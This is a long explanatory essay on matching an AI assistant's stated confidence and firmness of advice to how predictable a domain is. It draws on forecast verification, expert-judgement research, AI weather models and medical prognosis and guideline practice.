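# Matching the confidence of AI advice to how predictable the domain is

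## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to answer whatever a user types. People ask these assistants for advice on almost everything, including matters they would once have taken to a doctor or a broker. Meteorologists have argued for more than a century about how sure an adviser should sound, psychologists have done so since the 1950s, and both groups have collected measurements. AI assistants are new in that a single adviser answers questions in every field, often in much the same voice.

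Suppose an AI assistant gives a user four pieces of advice in the same assured tone: move tomorrow's picnic because it will rain, leave alone a mole that has grown since the spring because it is harmless, buy a company's shares because they are cheap and will be higher in a year, and book a trip because a ceasefire will hold until the summer. Forecasters predict tomorrow's rain well and single share prices hardly at all, but the user couldn't tell this from the wording of the advice.

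One proposal is that an AI assistant should advise firmly where human experts have a good record and hold back where their record is poor. Much of this may be right, but it derives a rule for how an AI should talk from a fact about human experts, and that inference takes several steps.

### Five things that can come apart

A *domain* is a field of questions, such as weather or foreign policy, and it usually contains easier and harder kinds of question. At least five things can differ from one domain to the next:

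1. *Predictability*: how accurate the best available forecaster can be, given what anyone can know at the time.
2. *Expert track record*: how accurate experts' past judgements proved when someone checked them against outcomes.
3. *The assistant's own accuracy*: how often this particular system is right on questions of this kind.
4. *Stated confidence*: the probability, in numbers or words, that an adviser gives to a claim being true.
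5. *Firmness*: how strongly an adviser recommends an action.

Experts can do badly in a domain that still has usable regularities. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites a review of 136 studies that compared professionals' judgements with those of mechanical rules, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The rules were often wrong too. They did better because they picked up weak cues and applied them the same way every time, which people do not. In those 63 studies, the outcomes were more predictable than the professionals' record suggested.

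A good record can also mislead, because some questions are easy. Meteorologists in the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, whose guide the World Meteorological Organization hosts, give the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. The forecast is nearly always right but takes no expertise. Meteorologists therefore distinguish accuracy from *skill*, the improvement over an unskilled forecast such as the average for the time of year.

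The assistant's own accuracy is separate from the experts' accuracy. An assistant that cannot see tonight's radar images is a poor source on tomorrow's rain, however good the meteorologists are. A model's ability to judge its own reliability may also vary across fields in a different way from human experts' accuracy. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied professional knowledge and worst in formal reasoning and natural science, although mathematicians and physicists are among the human experts with good records. These were exam questions with known answers, and the results for single models were too noisy to interpret, so they are little help in judging forecasts about events such as ceasefires. But they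 suggest that we can't infer how well a model judges its own reliability in a field from the human experts' record there.

People easily confuse an adviser's confidence in a prediction with the firmness of its recommendation. An adviser may think a mole 95% likely to be harmless and still insist on a visit to the doctor. Suppose the visit does 1 unit of harm, a missed cancer does 100, and the visit always prevents that loss. Then going is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 1%, so at 5% the advice should be firm even though the adviser expects good news. The meteorologists' guide makes a related point that deliberately forecasting fog too often at airports may be justified because the consequences of missing it are so serious. But this builds those consequences into the stated probability, and a user who weighs them differently can't recover the original estimate. An assistant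 that writes in sentences can give both its actual estimate of 5% and a firm recommendation to see the doctor.

### Scoring stated confidence

An adviser is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability come true. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. An adviser can have either without the other.

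The usual measure that reflects both is the Brier score, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Its modern form averages (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

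The squaring has a useful consequence. If the true probability of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster does best by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a formula with this property a *proper scoring rule*, and AI developers can use one as a reward in training. The second term is the expected score of a forecaster who knows the true probability and states it, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance. A raw score of 0.2 could therefore be excellent in one domain and poor in another, and comparing scores across domains mixes the forecaster's ability with the difficulty of the questions.

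Overconfidence makes scores on this scale much worse. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Their average score on such predictions is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25. They would have scored the same by answering 50% every time, even though their predictions were right more often than chance.

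However, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions, so the *base rate*, how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases, was 30%. Someone who forecast 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.21, but would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The actual forecaster did better, scoring about 0.095. (Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his own figures are double these, 0.42 and 0.19.) Brier also described a series of 85 forecasts with the opposite fault. Rain tended to be more frequent when the stated probability was higher, but the probabilities did not match how often it rained, so he advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

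If an assistant holds back by giving only the base rate whenever a domain is hard to predict, it will be honest and calibrated, but it will ignore whatever it knows about the particular case.

### Uncertainty that more knowledge would remove

An adviser can be unsure for two different reasons, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate with a coin toss and a Swahili word in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give a 50% chance that the coin will land heads and a 50% chance that "kichwa" means head rather than tail. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land. Researchers call uncertainty that can be removed *epistemic* and uncertainty that can't be removed *aleatoric*. Plainer terms are "reducible" and "irreducible".

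A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example in which a weather forecaster might be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or might have a best estimate of 20% based on very little data. The difference may not matter if the user must decide immediately, but it matters a good deal if the user can wait or get more information, because reducible uncertainty is a reason to firmly recommend doing so. The sensible advice about the mole is to have it examined, but for the share price there may be no information to find that other investors have not already used.

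The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is not fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two groups that overlap when plotted on one measurement, so some cases look like pure chance. Adding a second measurement separates the groups cleanly, which shows that the apparent chance came from a missing variable. For language models, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, count ignorance of events after the end of training as reducible, since the model can retrieve documents about them. An assistant without a search tool may not know whether a ceasefire broke down last week. With a search tool it can find out, and this changes both the size and the kind of its uncertainty about next summer.

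More data reduces uncertainty only if it bears on the question. Young (2026) proves this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden switch is set at random to 0 or 1, and observations can be made in two places. Every observation in the first place is a fair coin toss, whatever the switch, and every observation in the second equals the switch. If the question is about the second place but all the data come from the first, a million more observations from the first leave the answer at 50%, while one observation from the second settles it. Young concludes that it makes sense to call an uncertainty reducible only relative to a way of getting information. Calling a domain unpredictable is likewise a claim about the information people can get now, which a new instrument or test can make false.

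### When an expert's judgement deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein came to this question with opposite experiences of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions fast, usually by considering a single option that they had learned from past fires to recognise. Kahneman's thinking was shaped by assessing officer candidates for the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how he would do, but feedback from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value. The two expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed.

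They agreed that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, which are identifiable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. A trader guessing at a share price lacks valid cues, because if public information predicted the price, the price would already reflect it. Valid cues do not have to make the outcome certain. Poker counts as a high-validity environment because good bets reliably improve a player's chances, even though the player still loses many hands.

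On this basis Kahneman and Klein rate the validity of medicine as fairly high, and that of individual share prices and long-term political events as close to zero. For politics, they rely on Philip Tetlock's long study, in which experts did no better than newspaper readers, and infer that the task is impossible. That inference needs care, because the 63 studies in which mechanical rules beat professionals show that outcomes can be more predictable than the professionals' track record suggests. Their conditions also apply to intuition, meaning judgement that comes to mind without deliberate effort, and a field's knowledge can exceed what any one member has learned from experience. Larrick and Feiler note that medical students start with the results of thousands of past studies, and only then begin to learn from their own patients.

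An expert's feeling of confidence is little help here. Kahneman and Klein argue that this feeling often depends on whether the information is consistent, regardless of its quality, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can produce strong conviction. Experts then present such judgements too assertively, and listeners believe them more than they should. Language models have a similar weakness. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the example of a small model that repeatedly answered a mathematics question consistently but wrongly.

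If feeling is no guide, the task may be. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had reached opposite verdicts on experts because they had studied different work: decision researchers mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, and cognitive scientists at fields such as physics, where the material holds still. Kahneman and Klein give his lists of professions:

| Record | Professions |
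|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| On both lists | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau found that good performance was associated with predictable outcomes, experience, good feedback, and material that does not change while the expert is judging it.

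The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments *wicked* when feedback is missing or misleading, and *kind* when it is plentiful and accurate. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for detecting typhoid before anyone else could. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients he predicted would fall ill. A milder case is the manager who hires only applicants with high test scores and so never learns how the others would have done. A kind environment can be so noisy that nobody predicts well in it, but more cases still bring the learner closer to the truth, whereas in a wicked one they may only make the learner more confident. The physician's predictions all came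 true, so his story also shows the risk of using track records to set how confident an assistant sounds.

The professions on both of Shanteau's lists suggest that "domain" is too broad a category. Kahneman and Klein use the term *fractionated expertise* for skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others, which they think is the rule. Auditors may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. The split can occur even within what looks like a single question. Larrick and Feiler observe that analysts can value a company's shares sensibly, but that predicting how the price will move from there is close to impossible. An assistant with one level of confidence for "medicine" and another for "finance" would be too cautious on some questions and too confident on others within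 the same conversation. It would have to judge what kind of question it faces, and Kahneman and Klein warn that the limits of real expertise are hard to find, both for professionals and for the people watching them.

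## Weather: advice from forecasts with a measured record

Weather has the best-documented record of the four domains. Murphy and Winkler (1984) write in *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* that the first efforts to quantify the uncertainty in forecasts were made more than 75 years earlier. In 1965 the US National Weather Service began giving the public a numerical chance of rain nationwide. The alternative was to use vaguer qualifying terms. Stallard observed in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, a report on a trial at the Philadelphia office, that forecasters often did this because they could predict rain perfectly only for very short periods ahead.

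### Why forecasters became calibrated

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow soon finds out whether it rained, and makes another forecast the next day. The result is hard to dispute because the forecast defines what counts as rain, for example at least 0.01 inches at a given place between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. Physical models of the atmosphere provide a starting estimate, and decades of scored forecasts show whether it rains on more or less than 30% of the days given a 30% chance. Forecasters therefore have both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, valid cues and a chance to learn them.

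*Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) drew on several US forecasting programmes and concluded that forecasters could give calibrated probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) reports that the National Weather Service forecasts in Murphy and Winkler's sample had a skill score of about 31%, which is the percentage by which they improved on the Brier score of always stating the base rate.

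The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* groups weather forecasters with expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers. All three get regular feedback and show little or no overconfidence, though most other research finds that overconfidence is common. The forecasters' calibration is probably another case of fractionated expertise. It likely comes from practice at a particular task, so there is little reason to expect it to carry over to general-knowledge questions, where they get no such practice.

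Within weather forecasting, too, the task matters more than the forecaster. In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997) analysed temperature and precipitation forecasts and found much greater differences between tasks than between forecasters. A task's predictability was an excellent guide to the accuracy of its forecasts. The forecasters largely agreed with one another, beat a computer model then in use, and did about as well as a linear regression, a simple formula fitted to past cases.

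This supports basing confidence on the kind of question. However, Stewart and colleagues attribute the accuracy partly to high-quality information and computer guidance. An assistant has those advantages only if it looks up a current forecast.

### How confidence should fade with lead time

The largest of these checks is *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), which compared almost 13 million rain forecasts with what happened at 734 US weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. The table gives some of its skill scores, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the base rate, and a negative score is worse than the base rate. The paper analysed National Weather Service forecasts only up to three days ahead.

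| Days ahead | National Weather Service, Oct–Mar | National Weather Service, Apr–Sep | The Weather Channel, Oct–Mar | The Weather Channel, Apr–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.358 | 0.420 | 0.330 |
| 2 | 0.409 | 0.295 | 0.369 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.329 | 0.223 | 0.269 | 0.199 |
| 5 | – | – | 0.154 | 0.134 |
| 7 | – | – | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| 9 | – | – | −0.080 | −0.147 |

Skill also varies by region. In the cooler half of the year, the National Weather Service's one-day score ranged from 0.282 in the northern Rockies and Plains to 0.516 in the Southeast.

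Forecasts can stay calibrated at longer lead times even as their skill falls. Bickel and Kim point out that a stated probability should match how often it rains, whether the forecast is for the next hour or the next year. As skill falls, the forecasts should move closer to the base rate. For perfectly calibrated forecasts, the skill score equals the variance of the forecasts divided by the variance of the outcomes. If it rains on 21% of days, the variance of the outcomes is 0.21 × 0.79, or about 0.166. Calibrated forecasts then have a standard deviation around the base rate of about 26 percentage points with a skill score of 0.4, and about 9 points with a score of 0.05.

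The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead were overconfident. In Bickel and Kim's data from 2004 to 2006, these forecasts gave either a 0% or a 60% chance of rain nearly 40% of the time. The company's meteorologists rarely edited the computer forecasts beyond six days. When Bickel and Kim grouped the nine-day forecasts by stated probability, the actual frequency of rain ranged only from 12% to 32%. A calibrated forecaster with the same information would have stayed within that range. An assistant that repeated the 60% would have passed on the overconfidence, even though it was quoting a specialist source in a domain with a good record.

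### Rare events

Hail is harder to forecast than rain, partly because it is rare. Suppose hail falls at a certain place on 1 day in 200, and some pattern in the atmosphere appears on 80% of hail days but only 5% of other days. Over 10,000 days, the pattern would appear on 40 of the 50 days with hail and about 500 of the days without it. So when forecasters see the pattern, the chance of hail is only about 7%. This is about 15 times the base rate and may be very useful to a farmer or an airport, but hail is still unlikely.

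Forecasters also learn more slowly when an event is rare. A forecaster at this place would see hail about twice a year, so it would take many years to find out whether 7% was the right number.

### AI weather models and the limit of prediction

A physics-based model uses equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on about 40 years of reconstructed weather to predict the atmosphere a short time ahead, often 6 to 24 hours. Forecasters feed its output back into the model to get longer forecasts. Either kind of model can produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of those forecasts that show rain gives a probability of rain.

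These models are now in routine use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) launched its own in 2025. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes that year's gain in medium-range skill, which followed upgrades to the physics-based system, as one of the largest in recent years. Climate Impact Company, a private consultancy, gives figures for North American temperatures in its *Operational/AI Model Verification Report, North America, Past 30 Days*, from around the end of 2025. Skill scores were generally between 0.95 and 1 for the first five days. The consultancy rated outlooks for days 6 to 10 about 75% as good as short-range forecasts, and those for days 11 to 15 about 50% as good. ECMWF's AI ensemble did best at both of the longer ranges, followed by its physics-based ensemble. These percentages are only a rough guide because they cover a single month of temperature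 forecasts on one continent.

AI weather models beat the best physics-based models on many common measures and need far less computing. But Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models have trouble with small-scale detail and with extremes that have no precedent in the training data. A model's good average score may therefore be a poor guide to how far to trust its forecast of a record-breaking storm.

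The models also lack the *butterfly effect*, in which tiny errors at small scales grow very fast and spread to larger ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the data showed something much like it, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. The researchers conclude that AI weather models learn how small scales affect large ones without reproducing the fast growth of small-scale errors.

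They found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, a published AI model. The version that moves forward in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves in one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days. This result is weaker evidence than the experiment with the simple system, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, which gives its errors more chances to build up.

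The butterfly effect is the main reason to think that weather forecasts have a fixed limit. If errors always doubled every five days, halving the error in the starting measurements would always extend forecasts by five days. But if smaller errors grow faster, each halving adds less time than the one before, and no improvement in measurement can extend forecasts past a certain point. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual two-week estimate to a 1966 study that found a five-day doubling time in an early computer model. Later estimates they cite range from about 15 to 23 days, depending on the region and method.

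Vonich and Hakim think the limit may be much further off. They took 732 forecasts for 2020 by the AI model GraphCast and adjusted the starting conditions until each forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted over a longer period, some skill remained at 33 days.

However, they found these starting conditions only because they already knew what the weather had been, and they leave open whether anyone could do so in real time. When they put the same starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, which suggests that much of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Also, if AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, their success can't show that the real atmosphere can be forecast that far ahead.

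The practical limit for an assistant giving advice now is shorter. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' own model forecast large-scale pressure patterns with skill for about nine days, and the US rain forecasts in the table had almost no skill after a week. Some broader conditions can be predicted further ahead. ECMWF (2025) reports that its seasonal forecasts correctly predicted the 2024 shift in Pacific sea temperatures from El Niño, the warm phase, to La Niña, the cool one. An assistant may therefore have good grounds for a statement about the Pacific next season even when it has none for predicting rain on a particular Saturday next month.

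### From a probability to advice

The 1% threshold for having a mole examined is one case of a general rule. Suppose that protection costs *C*, that rain would cause a loss *L* without it, and that protection prevents the whole loss. If the probability of rain is *p*, going without protection costs *pL* on average, while protection costs *C* whether it rains or not. Protection is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

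*p* > *C*/*L*.

Meteorologists call this the *cost-loss rule*. If protection prevents only part of the damage, *L* is the part it prevents.

A couple planning an outdoor wedding sees a forecast with a 20% chance of rain. They can hire a tent for $500, and rain without one would cost them $5,000, so their threshold for hiring it is a 10% chance of rain. At 20%, they would lose $1,000 on average without the tent, twice the price of hiring it, so an adviser should firmly tell them to hire it. A cyclist with the same forecast can take a bus for $4 and would pay $20 to avoid a soaking. The cyclist's threshold is exactly 20%, so riding and taking the bus are equally good and the forecast doesn't justify firm advice. If the cyclist would pay only $10 to stay dry, the threshold rises to 40%, and an adviser should recommend riding.

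The domain, the forecast and its reliability are the same for all of these people. The advice differs because *pL* − *C*, the average gain from protection, is $500 for the couple and zero for the first cyclist. An assistant therefore needs to know something about the user's stakes to decide how firm to be. If it doesn't, it can ask, or give the probability and explain the threshold. The rule counts only average losses, so a couple who could not afford to lose $5,000 should hire the tent at a lower probability than the rule's threshold.

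Predictability still matters because it limits how much *p* can vary. If calibrated nine-day forecasts stay between 12% and 32%, they can only change the plans of people whose thresholds fall in that range. Closer to the day, the range widens and the forecast becomes useful to more people. If the couple can still get a tent two days before the wedding, the best advice nine days ahead is to wait for a better forecast.

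### The wet bias

Some broadcasters have overstated small chances of rain, which is called *wet bias*. Bickel and Kim found a large wet bias at The Weather Channel. In their data, the channel forecast a 20% chance of same-day rain 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of those times. Its same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

A common explanation is that the audience resents unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine, so a broadcaster has a reason to overstate the chance of rain. In effect, the broadcaster applies the cost-loss rule for the audience and assumes that everyone has the same stakes. The couple would have spent $500 on a tent because of the raised forecast, although their average loss without one, at the true probability of 5.5%, is $275.

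Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with a meteorologist at the company, suggest that the bias came from its software instead. The company's forecasters adjusted probabilities indirectly, by changing a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. It counted anything up to 29% as dry and seems to have treated all "dry" probabilities as nearly equivalent. Their data can show the bias but not anyone's motive. Better software would fix a bias caused by the software, but not one caused by people's motives.

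The bias varied over time and between forecasters. In Bickel and colleagues' later data, The Weather Channel's one-day forecasts for the warmer months gave an average 22.5% chance of rain, and it rained 21.8% of the time. The National Weather Service's three-day forecasts for the same months were too low, averaging 15.8% when it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because the service generally did not display chances of 0% or 10%, and the researchers counted every blank as zero.

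### Turning numbers into words

Weather services often attach fixed probabilities to words. In National Weather Service forecasts, a "slight chance" of rain traditionally means about 20%, a "chance" means 30% to 50%, and "likely" means 60% to 70%. A reader who knows the scale can convert the word to a number, and anyone can check that number against how often it rained.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested whether language models can use such a scale in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine models, most of them small, simulated predictions on six subjects, including floods, cancer, gambling and restaurants. Each prediction was a list of 100 probability estimates. The models had to choose one of seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", for how likely the event was, and one of seven others for how certain the prediction was. A model scored well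 if its terms rose in the same order as the underlying numbers, and lost marks for leaving terms unused. This standard is looser than calibration in the usual sense, because there were no outcomes to check.

GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood. It always chose the same term for the same input, and the subject made almost no difference. Its choices differed from the numerical ranges that experts attach to these terms by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with 24 to 41 points for the other models. All the models tended to overstate likelihood, GPT-5.4 by only about 1 point. For most of the other models, the subject affected how well the words matched the numbers, but Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found no consistent difference between high and low stakes.

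The models did much worse at describing how certain a prediction was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, no model scored above 0.40, and all of them used middling terms such as "somewhat certain". Giving them the summary statistics did not help, which suggests that they had trouble choosing the words rather than reading the numbers.

The test may make this weakness look worse than it is. Models lost marks for not saying "completely uncertain", but that was never a natural description, because even in the least certain predictions the estimates had a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points. Measuring uncertainty by the variance of the estimates instead raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57. The weakness also matters less for tomorrow's rain than for many other questions, because the weather service has already combined its uncertainties into one probability, which an assistant can quote next to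 the word.

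## Medicine: firm on some questions, not on others

Medicine is a clear case of fractionated expertise, because doctors' track record differs between working out what is wrong with a patient (*diagnosis*), predicting what will happen (*prognosis*), and choosing a treatment. The choice of treatment also depends on more than predictions.

### Diagnosis: accuracy falls faster than confidence

In a 2013 experiment, 118 general internists from across the United States diagnosed four written cases online, two easier and two harder. The information arrived in stages, as it might in a clinic: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results, and finally the definitive test results. After each stage, the doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average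 confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4.

The 5.8% figure doesn't represent everyday practice, because the researchers chose those cases for their difficulty, and a rating of 6.4 out of 10 isn't exactly a 64% probability. Still, a patient listening to these doctors could barely have told an easy case from a very hard one. The more confident doctors also requested fewer additional tests, so those who were confident and wrong were probably less likely to discover the mistake.

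Feedback may help doctors judge their own accuracy only where they already know enough to use it. In an experiment with medical interns, reported in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, confidence explained 6% of the variation in accuracy on easy cases without feedback, and 22% with the more helpful of two kinds of feedback. On difficult cases it explained 1% or 2%, with or without feedback. A possible reason, suggested in the dermatology paper *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, is that judging whether a diagnosis is right takes the same knowledge as making it. If so, doctors will be worst at judging their own accuracy on the kinds of cases they most often get wrong.

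How difficult a case seems may be a better guide to accuracy than how confident the reader feels. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of suspicious spots on the face, readers were generally more accurate on cases they thought were easier, but did not seem to be more accurate when they felt more confident. They scored 100% on many of the "easy" spots even when they said they were not confident.

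Doctors also tend to overestimate how likely diseases are. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 primary care practitioners and found this error for common diagnoses, both before and after the practitioners saw a test result. An assistant that copied their judgement would make the same error.

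### Prognosis: poor single guesses, better ranges

In *Extent and Determinants of Error in Doctors' Prognoses in Terminally Ill Patients* (2000), Christakis and Lamont studied patients entering five hospice programmes in Chicago. When a patient enrolled, the researchers telephoned the referring doctor and asked for a best guess of how long the patient would live. They collected guesses from 343 doctors about 468 patients, whose median survival was 24 days. Only 20% of the guesses came within a third of the actual survival time, while 63% were too long and 17% too short. Overall, the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3, which would mean a guess of about four months for a patient who lived 24 days.

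A margin of a third is narrow when someone has three weeks to live, but many of the doctors' guesses also missed a wider one. According to UChicago Medicine's *Doctors overestimate survival times for terminal patients* (2000), 55% of the guesses were more than twice the actual survival time. Doctors who knew the patient better were more likely to be wrong, and Christakis thought this was because they did not want to believe the patient would do poorly. They gave these guesses to researchers, not patients, so a wish to comfort the patient is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

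Later studies give a more mixed picture. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) covered 42 studies of patients with incurable illness. When clinicians had to choose a category, such as "days", "weeks" or "months", they were right 23% to 78% of the time, and no type of clinician was consistently better than the others. *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care* found no improvement from the oldest studies to the newest, despite decades of progress in medical tests.

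Even within prognosis, some statements are more reliable than others. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* covers 1,833 patients with advanced cancer. When doctors predicted that a patient would die within a week, they were right 77% of the time. But they predicted only 37% of the deaths that occurred within a week. A family should therefore take such a warning seriously, but shouldn't be reassured if the doctor doesn't give one.

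Accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. Four of the studies that White and colleagues reviewed asked for the probability that a patient would survive to a certain date, and these tended to show greater accuracy. Given one patient who survived and one who did not, the clinicians would have given the survivor the better chance about three times in four. This figure measures discrimination, the ability to rank patients by their chance of survival, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities were well calibrated.

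Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, asked cancer specialists to think of patients similar to each of 102 people with incurable cancer, and to estimate how long 90%, 50% and 10% of them would live. These worst-case, middle and best-case estimates were well calibrated. For example, 10% of the patients died sooner than their worst-case estimate. Their median survival was 12 months, much longer than that of the Chicago patients, and specialists made all the estimates, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole difference in results. But the study shows that doctors can be honest and informative about a future they can't predict precisely. An assistant asked "How long have I got?" could also give a range for similar patients and explain what would put this person nearer one end of it.

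### Treatment: how GRADE separates evidence from advice

Doctors who write treatment guidelines have had to decide how firm to be when the evidence is poor. Many use a system called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. A panel using it gives two separate ratings. It rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and it rates its recommendation as strong or weak. (Many panels now say "conditional" instead of "weak".)

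Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013) say in *GRADE guidelines* that the strength of a recommendation should depend on the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, how patients value them and how much those values vary, and the cost. Aspirin after a heart attack gets a strong recommendation because it saves lives, costs little and has few side effects.

Good evidence can still lead to a weak recommendation if patients want different things. Almost all young people with lymphoma will accept the side effects of chemotherapy for a longer life, but some older patients will not. Even if a panel knew exactly how much the treatment would extend older patients' lives, it could still have no single answer for all of them.

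Panels sometimes put numbers on these values. Doctors often prescribe blood thinners to people with an irregular heartbeat to prevent strokes, but the drugs can cause serious bleeding. One American panel assumed that a typical patient would consider one stroke as bad as three serious stomach or bowel bleeds. On that assumption, the drug is worthwhile if it prevents more than one stroke for every three bleeds it causes. In a survey that Andrews and colleagues describe, most patients at risk would accept a 22% chance of bleeding to cut their chance of a stroke by 8%, a similar ratio. A few would accept only a small risk of bleeding for that benefit. An assistant with perfect figures for both risks would still need to ask how much bleeding risk the patient would accept to prevent a stroke.

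### Strong advice on weak evidence

Andrews and colleagues discourage strong recommendations when certainty is low, but allow them in five situations:

| What the panel knows | Strong recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The patient may die, and weak evidence suggests that a treatment helps | For the treatment | Vitamin K or plasma for someone on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull |
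| The benefit is uncertain, but the harm or high cost is well established | Against | Whole-body scans to look for cancer in healthy people |
| Weak evidence suggests two options work equally well, and good evidence shows that one is less harmful | For the less harmful option | Clearing a stomach infection, instead of radiation or surgery, for an early stomach lymphoma |
| Good evidence shows that two options work equally well, and weak evidence suggests that one is more harmful | Against the possibly harmful option | Avoiding ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, in pregnancy |
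| The benefit is modest, and weak evidence suggests a possible catastrophe | Against | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

In all five, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. If ACE inhibitors turn out to be safe in pregnancy, the women who avoided them will have lost almost nothing, because other drugs work just as well. Under the cost-loss rule, a panel doesn't need to know the probability precisely if every plausible value falls on the same side of the threshold.

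Hormone replacement therapy is the standard example of overconfident medical advice. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that it greatly reduced heart disease in women after the menopause, and equally weak evidence suggested that it increased breast cancer. Guideline panels recommended the therapy in terms that doctors took as strong, and many doctors urged it on their patients. Randomised trials later showed that it did increase breast cancer and did not protect the heart, at least in women well past the menopause. Andrews and colleagues think the panels should have made a weak recommendation for the therapy, or perhaps even against it, so that each woman could decide according to how she felt about the risks.

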